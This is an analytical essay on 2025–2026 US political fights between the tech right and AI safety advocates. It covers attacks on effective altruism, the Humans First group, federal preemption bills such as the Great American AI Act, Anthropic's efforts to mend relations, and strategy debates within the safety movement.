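"Woke AI" was a serious rival to effective altruism as the main target. The title of Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* summarises Sacks's view. He feared that governments would use AI to control what people know. According to Rude Vulture, he said that if Democrats were in office, they would be censoring people and "promoting DEI values through AI" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). In the same remarks, he praised Trump for having no "doomer neurosis".

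When Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 that the government take equity in AI companies, Sacks also attacked him, calling the idea a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Trump was considering public stakes at the time. Sacks was willing to argue with the president's idea and warned against nationalisation, but he used the insult only for Sanders's version.

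Child-safety groups got concessions rather than insults. South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs* reports that Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who campaigns against large technology companies, said the industry now accepted that any federal law had to address "children, conservatives, communities, and creators". The White House endorsed the same list in March 2026, and the list does not include catastrophic risk.

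The division had exceptions. In *Four 'C'heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, complains that some industry lobbyists describe AI guardrails as a "liberal cause". If so, those lobbyists were applying the outsider label to religious conservatives too. The institute was defending Blackburn's bill. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, she lists the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's supporters, along with bereaved parents and the recording industry.

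Unions are harder to fit into Leicht's account. They mostly support Democrats, so the tech right would have lost very little by attacking them, yet it does not seem to have run a comparable campaign against them over AI. Unions were less closely connected with the warnings about extinction than safety advocates were.

Safety advocates were therefore one of several targets, and probably the one that the tech right insulted most from October 2025 onward. Anthropic drew more of those insults than any nonprofit. The main target, measured by laws and money, was state regulation of all kinds, including the child-safety and discrimination laws that the ten-year moratorium would have blocked. Leicht's puzzle looks smaller by that measure, because the tech right also fought the people who wanted to restrict chatbots or protect jobs, though it bargained with them and was more polite.

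### Humans First

Humans First is a good test of Leicht's account because its organisers had recruited people whom the tech right could not easily dismiss as outsiders. In March 2026, about 75 people met in a Manhattan church hall to hear the group's case against the influence of AI money in politics. Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks shared Jordan Schachtel's essay about the group on X and called it "a censorship power play". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the post drew more than 21 million views and that Musk called the essay "troubling". Sacks shared the essay two months before Bannon and other Trump loyalists signed the group's letter.

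In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel alleges that effective altruists knew conservatives distrusted them, so they built a vehicle with "populist aesthetics" and hired conservatives to front it.

His account of the group's origins is mostly accurate. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026. The center incubated the group and lent it money. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* found that the group had not repaid the loan by the summer and would not say how large it was. Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Open Philanthropy also provides most of Transformer's funding, so Transformer had little reason to exaggerate these ties.

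Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years, and that Humans First had separated from it before she joined. Humans First owes the center an undisclosed sum, so it is not fully independent, though the two may be separate on paper.

Schachtel's suggestion that the conservatives were being used is less convincing. Joe Allen, a co-founder of Humans First, had attacked AI on Bannon's *War Room* for years. He considers trying to build something greater than the human mind blasphemous, and he thinks the warnings of extinction are exaggerated. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged," he told NBC News. Conservatives and effective altruists also overlap. Another member of Humans First is both, and he complained that Sacks had misrepresented a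 safety campaign.

The organisers did, however, look for conservatives. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says members of the center asked him who could lead the conservative half, and he suggested Kremer. Campaigns often recruit this way, but Humans First was not a spontaneous uprising. One of its organisers told NBC News about the incubation and the loan in the week of Sacks's post, so the group was not hiding them from reporters by then.

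"Censorship" is the weakest part of the charge. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Bannon summed up the May letter as a demand for "mandatory testing and government approval". A hostile government could abuse the power to approve models, including by controlling their output. That risk is an argument against the power no matter who asks for it, and the letter called for Trump's own administration to exercise it.

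Schachtel concedes that the AI scepticism of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may be genuine, but writes that effective altruists "harvested" those views rather than creating them. If Leicht is right, we would expect almost exactly this argument, because it lets a critic blame outsiders for an opinion that powerful insiders hold. Schachtel does criticise Bannon too, however, hinting that his promotion of the group might be part of an undisclosed influence operation.

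The group's next move helps separate the complaint about money from the complaint about policy. In April it dropped its progressive wing, made Kremer its chair and began hiring veterans of Trump's campaigns. Transformer reports that these changes inflamed the critics, especially once the group began organising protests against data centres. If they had mainly minded the ties to the left, the changes should have calmed some of them. Andreessen called the group's use of a progressive fundraising platform "concerning", and Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, accused it of relying on a leftist network to set up its protests. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, compared Kremer to the officer who led the storming of the Bastille.

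The loan was still outstanding, so the complaint about funding still applied. But Leamer was attacking Kremer herself, whose loyalty to Trump nobody doubts, and that goes against a strict version of Leicht's argument. Perhaps the tech right will attack a Republican who has neither an office nor Bannon's audience. The explanation based on organised campaigning also fits, since Leamer works for an industry group and Transformer describes Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, the group with Sacks's blessing.

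The protesters don't fit the label "astroturf" either. The 30 or so demonstrators Transformer met at a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They were there to stop a data centre in their town. The local organiser had heard from progressives who feared Humans First was too right-wing.

The Future of Life Institute faces a similar suspicion over *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which grew out of a conference in New Orleans. Its signatories include the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and a parents' group. On 15 September, the day after Trump's posts about a hoax, the institute put Sanders and Bannon on the same stage in Washington. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders asked for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while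 Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the American industry from China. If the institute controlled its guests, it would probably have kept them from contradicting each other on China, the most important point of foreign policy.

The critics of Humans First had found a real financial link, and they used it to avoid arguing with conservatives about AI. The Center for AI Safety responded by disowning effective altruism, writing, "The less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better."

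### Critics outside the tech right

Many people with no interest in the Republican Party harshly criticize effective altruism (EA). The writer Venkatesh Rao has been friendly for almost twenty years with members of the rationalist community, an online movement about clear thinking that overlaps heavily with EA. In *EA Safety* (2026), he treats rationalists, effective altruists, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry as one "EA formation". He considers their stated aims mostly good but objects that they combine very abstract moral reasoning with a strong urge to act on its conclusions.

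Rao distinguishes doubt within a model from doubt about the model. A person can lower the chance of some outcome from 80% to 60% and look modest without asking whether a framework that turns every value into a number has left something out. He thinks effective altruists are good at revising such numbers but rarely question the framework well. Palantir's Shyam Sankar similarly criticised them for comparing all human needs on one scale. Rao, however, wants checks on the movement's growing power and does not present them as a way to serve American dominance.

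Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, shares the administration's taste for ridicule but wants more regulation. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) points out that aviation experts spent years on dull, realistic dangers such as drones hitting passenger jets. Greenwood then imagines a government that ignored them and paid recent graduates to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. The joke assumes that extinction from AI is as far-fetched as the dogs, which is the point in dispute. But the grievance behind it is common among people who work on present harms and see the money go elsewhere.

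*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the European civil-society group AlgorithmWatch, describes both Altman and MacAskill as treating superintelligence as inevitable. In *Cult like effective altruism spreads* (2026), the philosopher Leif Wenar says effective altruists "want to be Superman" and calls egoism their fatal flaw. Torres accuses the movement of hypocrisy, citing an $18.5 million estate in Oxfordshire that an EA organisation bought while its leaders advertised their modest lives.

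These critics agree with the tech right that effective altruists are a small, wealthy group who trust their own reasoning too much and have too much influence over AI, but they disagree about almost everything that should follow from that. Coalition politics can't have caused a dislike that a left-wing philosopher, a drone expert and a European nonprofit all share. Some of it must come from what effective altruists believe and have done, which supports the critics' stated case and the explanation based on past mistakes. Rao, Torres and Greenwood also all published within nine days in September 2026, so not everyone who attacked the movement that month was following the White House.

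The technology donors who vote Democratic are a different case, because they have money at stake. The anonymous donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists are crazy, and that their claims about AI safety are "bullshit", had invested in an AI company. The investor Ron Conway was among the first backers of Leading the Future, alongside Andreessen Horowitz. Conway and Andreessen support different parties but have similar investments, so commercial interest explains their agreement better than party does. It doesn't explain everything, since Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested in Anthropic, yet they have paid for much of the safety movement.

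Party politics better explains whom the administration left alone. An official who sincerely objected to longtermist billionaires shaping the future of AI might have criticized Musk too. Torres faults MacAskill for befriending Musk, whom Torres calls "one of the most evil people on Earth". New Humanist used Musk's appearance at a Trump rally in October 2024 to argue that longtermism and other extreme ideas from Silicon Valley were "infiltrating our political system".

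## Whether different conduct would have reduced the hostility

Better conduct should have reduced the hostility if the safety movement's mistakes caused it, but should have made little difference if the critics were protecting investments or looking for a convenient enemy. Several attempts at compromise in 2025 and 2026 allow only a rough test, because the people making peace were usually fighting about something else in the same months. It also matters whether a group corrected a mistake or gave up what it was asking for. An investor who dislikes safety rules for their cost will become friendlier once nobody is asking for them, so a truce reached by dropping demands doesn't prove that bad conduct caused the fight.

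### The proposal to trade preemption for safety rules

On 2 October 2025, after leaving the White House, Dean Ball published a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which he explained in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The draft would require developers that spend heavily on AI research to tell the public how they test for severe risks and reduce them. Ball based this requirement on research spending so that it would cover Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence. Companies with widely used chatbots would also have to publish how they intend their models to behave, including any political slant they impose and any changes they make for children.

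In return, for three years states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Courts could still apply ordinary law on negligence, fraud and civil rights to AI. The disclosure duties would be permanent. This was a much better offer to safety advocates than the ten-year moratorium, which would have given them nothing.

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht endorsed the idea a week later but thought it offered safety advocates too little. California had just enacted similar disclosure rules, and Congress seemed unlikely to override them soon, so advocates would have been making concessions for something they already had. He thought the industry would have to accept at least light testing before release, or some regulation of the largest developers as companies. Andreessen Horowitz could withhold its endorsement and complain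 in public while privately telling congressional offices that it would not fight the bill.

To reach a deal, safety advocates would have to accept preemption broader than the regulation they received in return. They would also have to stop adding provisions on other harms to the bill, which would anger the unions and child-safety groups that had helped them defeat the moratorium. Leicht wanted the talks to start in private because a group that negotiated publicly and failed would have offended its allies without gaining anything.

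Leicht wanted a quick deal between safety advocates and their Silicon Valley opponents because he expected both camps to lose influence as voters began to care about AI. A child-safety group has no particular reason to risk its bill for a clause about frontier models, so a lobbyist could easily get that clause cut. But a deal would have driven away the safety advocates' only partners with real influence among Republicans, although Leicht thought those partners would eventually drop them anyway. His own explanation of why Sacks attacked safety advocates implies that losing these partners would have made the advocates even safer to attack.

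The two sides did not make a deal. About a week after proposing one, Leicht reported a broadly positive response but complained that people on both sides thought they were above it. He said some in the tech right believed they had all the leverage, while some safety advocates were waiting for the tech right to lose power. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering twelve days after Ball published his draft.

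By late November the two camps were preparing for a fight. Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption* describes a leaked draft of Trump's order against state laws, Leading the Future's $10 million campaign for preemption, and a new super PAC on the safety side. He thought Leading the Future had damaged its own credibility by choosing Alex Bores as its first target, since most people considered Bores's bill moderate. The group had begun to say it wanted a federal framework but had not proposed any text.

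The White House did not offer Ball's trade in 2026 either. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* found that the administration's framework for Congress would have overridden state laws without creating a new regulator or setting any national policy on frontier risk. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed parts of the framework but refused to support it because it would have replaced the most important state laws with "essentially nothing".

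The episode somewhat supports the view that interests drove the conflict, because the industry's side kept asking for preemption without offering the concessions its own sympathisers had suggested. But the leading safety groups did not publicly offer the trade either, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sacks would have responded with a truce. The groups may have offered it privately, as Leicht recommended.

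The administration was able to bargain. In June 2026 it was negotiating with Marsha Blackburn over a package that would combine preemption with child-safety rules, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Blackburn had a vote in the Senate and had already blocked one moratorium, so the negotiation is good evidence for Leicht's view that the tech right treats people according to the trouble they can cause.

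### The Great American AI Act

After months of looking for a Democrat to join him on preemption, Representative Jay Obernolte persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had motivated her. On 4 June the two published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Leicht had doubted the previous October that a scare like Mythos would do much for frontier safety in Congress, so Trahan's decision weakens one of his reasons for hurrying.

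| | Ball's draft, October 2025 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | High research spending, or a widely used chatbot | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Federal duties | Publish safety practices and intended model behaviour | Publish safety frameworks and model reports; report serious incidents; submit to outside audits |
| Federal oversight | Mainly disclosure to the public | A regulator with $100 million a year, which would license the auditors |
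| State laws blocked for three years | Those aimed at developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models |
| State powers kept | General laws and court-made liability | General laws, court-made liability and rules on AI use after release |

The regulator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). He thought it would fix real weaknesses in the state laws. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, complies with California's law by publishing a vague safety framework, and California cannot realistically demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could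 set a minimum standard. Illinois's audit law has AI companies pay auditors of their choice, who may compete to be the least troublesome. The draft would let federal officials write rules on conflicts of interest and take away an auditor's licence.

Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. No existing law overrides state rules "specifically regulating" something, so nobody can be sure how courts would read the phrase. He expected them to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, the draft would override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also override chatbot child-safety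 rules that a company can meet only by changing how it trains the model.

For three years, states would also be unable to respond to new dangers in model development. The draft would make companies hire auditors but did not clearly require them to follow the auditors' recommendations. Bullock predicted that most of the safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if it overrode only the three state laws on catastrophic risk, in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix some of the other defects.

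Many of the bill's opponents came out against it before the draft was published. On 21 May, two weeks before the draft came out, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trahan to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws", in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026). Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) backed a petition against her with Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others, which MacKenzie announced for ARI in *Voters Warn Trahan*. The petition had more than 3,800 signatures at its launch. ARI also seems to have announced its advertisements before the draft was public, since MacKenzie's announcement of them refers to a bill that Trahan was still working on.

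MASSterList's *Keller on States' Rights and a Bizarre AI Battle* describes two advertisements with a six-figure budget. One showed footage of 1960s civil rights marches, followed by the claim that "AI oligarchs want to roll back civil rights" and that Trahan was "taking their side". The other set grim headlines to "Amazing Grace". Leicht adds that one advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children and the campaign ignored the draft's benefits for safety.

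ARI had a respectable reason to oppose the bill. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, it argued that states had protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was more balanced, praising the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but telling reporters that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax.

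Opposition extended well beyond safety groups. State lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter of opposition, publicised in Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, had organised the letter with an Ohio Republican and ARI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Safety groups probably could not have saved the draft by supporting it, and Leicht agrees that it was unlikely to pass.

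Leicht worried more that the next politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or privacy might now expect a hostile advertising campaign for trying to compromise. According to him, the groups believed that rising public concern would bring a better deal later, and they had committed themselves to allies who would never accept preemption in return for frontier rules alone. He liked the draft but considers both tactical judgements reasonable.

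Waiting for a better law looks somewhat better after the Democrats' victory in November 2026, but such a law is far from certain because Trump can still veto bills and ordinary bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Bullock's objections to the text would have justified asking for amendments, but not telling voters that Trahan had sided with oligarchs against civil rights. ARI treated her much as Sacks treats safety advocates, presenting a policy disagreement as service to a selfish interest.

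This may have confirmed some critics' belief that safety groups will oppose any compromise, but it does not seem to have caused the September attacks. None of the passages Curi and Caputo quote from the White House memo concerns preemption. It would also have been awkward to accuse safety groups of refusing to support preemption of state laws, because many Republicans had refused too.

### Anthropic's attempts at repair

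Anthropic tried to shed the effective altruism label and improve its relations with the administration, with limited success in both. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the label and that it seemed "a bit of an outdated term". Curi and Caputo note that Dario Amodei has also told interviewers he is not an effective altruist.

Some effective altruists found this evasive. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* pointed out that Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic in January 2025. Amanda Askell, who had said EA was not a theme of the company, was once married to William MacAskill. Anthropic also kept hiring people with ties to EA. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith moved there from Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

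These ties do not make the denials false, since a person can marry or hire an effective altruist without sharing the philosophy. But the ties made the denials easy to attack, and the memo's passage "The Anthropic knot" draws on the family connections. If the company had acknowledged the history and explained where it disagrees with EA, critics would have had less to uncover, though this probably would not have satisfied them.

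Anthropic's overtures to the administration had no visible effect at first. Amodei made a conciliatory statement in October 2025, and Sacks widened his attack within weeks. Chris Liddell, a former Trump official, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, the same month that Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products.

That February, however, Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's contract terms and gave $20 million to Public First Action, so its conduct was only partly conciliatory. An official could reasonably have noticed the donation and ignored the new director. The effect of the September dinner is just as hard to judge, because although Sacks's tone had improved by mid-October, when he was disputing the details of a draft bill, the news had also turned to other subjects by then.

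A company's conduct probably did affect how officials treated it. OpenAI's Sam Altman had made peace with Trump, and when he called for slower development in September 2026, nobody in the White House circulated a memo about his beliefs. But Altman had been useful to the president and had agreed to a contract that Anthropic found unacceptable; he had not corrected an earlier mistake about AI safety. His case fits an explanation based on loyalty or interests at least as well as one based on the safety movement's errors.

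Anthropic could also change its tone more easily than its message. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without such jobs are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. If he is right that the leaders are sincere, a more polite tone from Amodei will not placate critics who are offended by the warnings themselves.

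### Whether to build a mass movement

Safety advocates have drawn nearly opposite lessons from this. Leicht thinks they should not try to create a popular movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. He also expects a populist movement to stop campaigning on extinction risk, because people will turn out more readily over data centres or child safety than over rules on frontier models.

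John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for a general audience, responded angrily under one of Leicht's essays. He wrote that everyone had a right to understand the danger and form an opinion about it, and called Leicht's attitude "shocking". Leicht replied that he had nothing against people organising for themselves. He objected to "building and incubating this popular engagement strategically", because opponents could then call even the sincere participants astroturf. Humans First was open to this charge because of its loan from the Center for AI Safety.

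Supporters of a broader base say the quiet approach has already failed. Alex McCoy, who led outreach to the left for Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will write AI laws anyway and will listen to whichever constituencies show up. He thinks worries about jobs and surveillance are symptoms of the same problem that safety advocates describe, which is that a few unaccountable people are building something too powerful. Existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll by Seismic, so safety advocates may need to join other causes to get it onto the agenda. Leicht could cite the same poll as a reason to expect those causes to displace it later.

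Insiders had noticed the isolation too. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts about the community's big mistakes, "being too insular" was one of the main complaints. A former Biden official told *Politico* that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

A larger movement is also harder to control. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models.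 PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. A single attack could still badly damage a small movement.

The example of Humans First partly supports both sides. The administration adopted a weaker version of the testing that the group's letter had requested, although the Mythos model may have influenced that decision more than the letter did. But the insults continued even after the group moved to the right. A broader base may therefore help safety advocates win policies without reducing the hostility toward them.

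### Breaking with the AI companies

Other critics inside the movement think it was a mistake to get so close to the companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in the same survey of experts that people would be suspicious if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by campaigners against climate change. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a split between people who rely on companies' voluntary commitments and people who want binding standards like those for medicines.

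The argument became much more public in the autumn of 2026. On 9 September, before the Pentagon's post about "Americanism", Hendrycks warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. The White House memo's author later made a cruder version of this complaint, accusing effective altruists of putting "possible machine minds" ahead of Americans. On 19 November, Williams argued in AI Frontiers, the magazine that had published Hendrycks's essay, that "humanists" should now take the lead from effective altruists.

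*The MisAnthropic Statement* is about Anthropic and does not mention effective altruism, although its last sentence urges readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The contact addresses belong to the Center for AI Safety. The signatories include the leaders of PauseAI, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, Joe Allen of Humans First and Émile Torres. Steven Pinker also signed it, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Tim Estes, who chairs the conservative Alliance for a Better Future.

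The statement proposes no policy, which is why so many people with different politics could sign it. Verdon wants AI built as fast as possible and PauseAI wants it stopped. Both can agree that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", but the signatories would disagree widely on what to do about it.

If critics mainly object to safety advocates' ties to Anthropic, the statement should win the nonprofits some goodwill, because it comes close to Sacks's own charge of regulatory capture. It is too early to tell whether it has. But many of the safety campaigners who signed it want far stricter limits on AI than Anthropic does. Breaking with the company may answer the charge of self-interest while moving them even further from what the tech right would accept.
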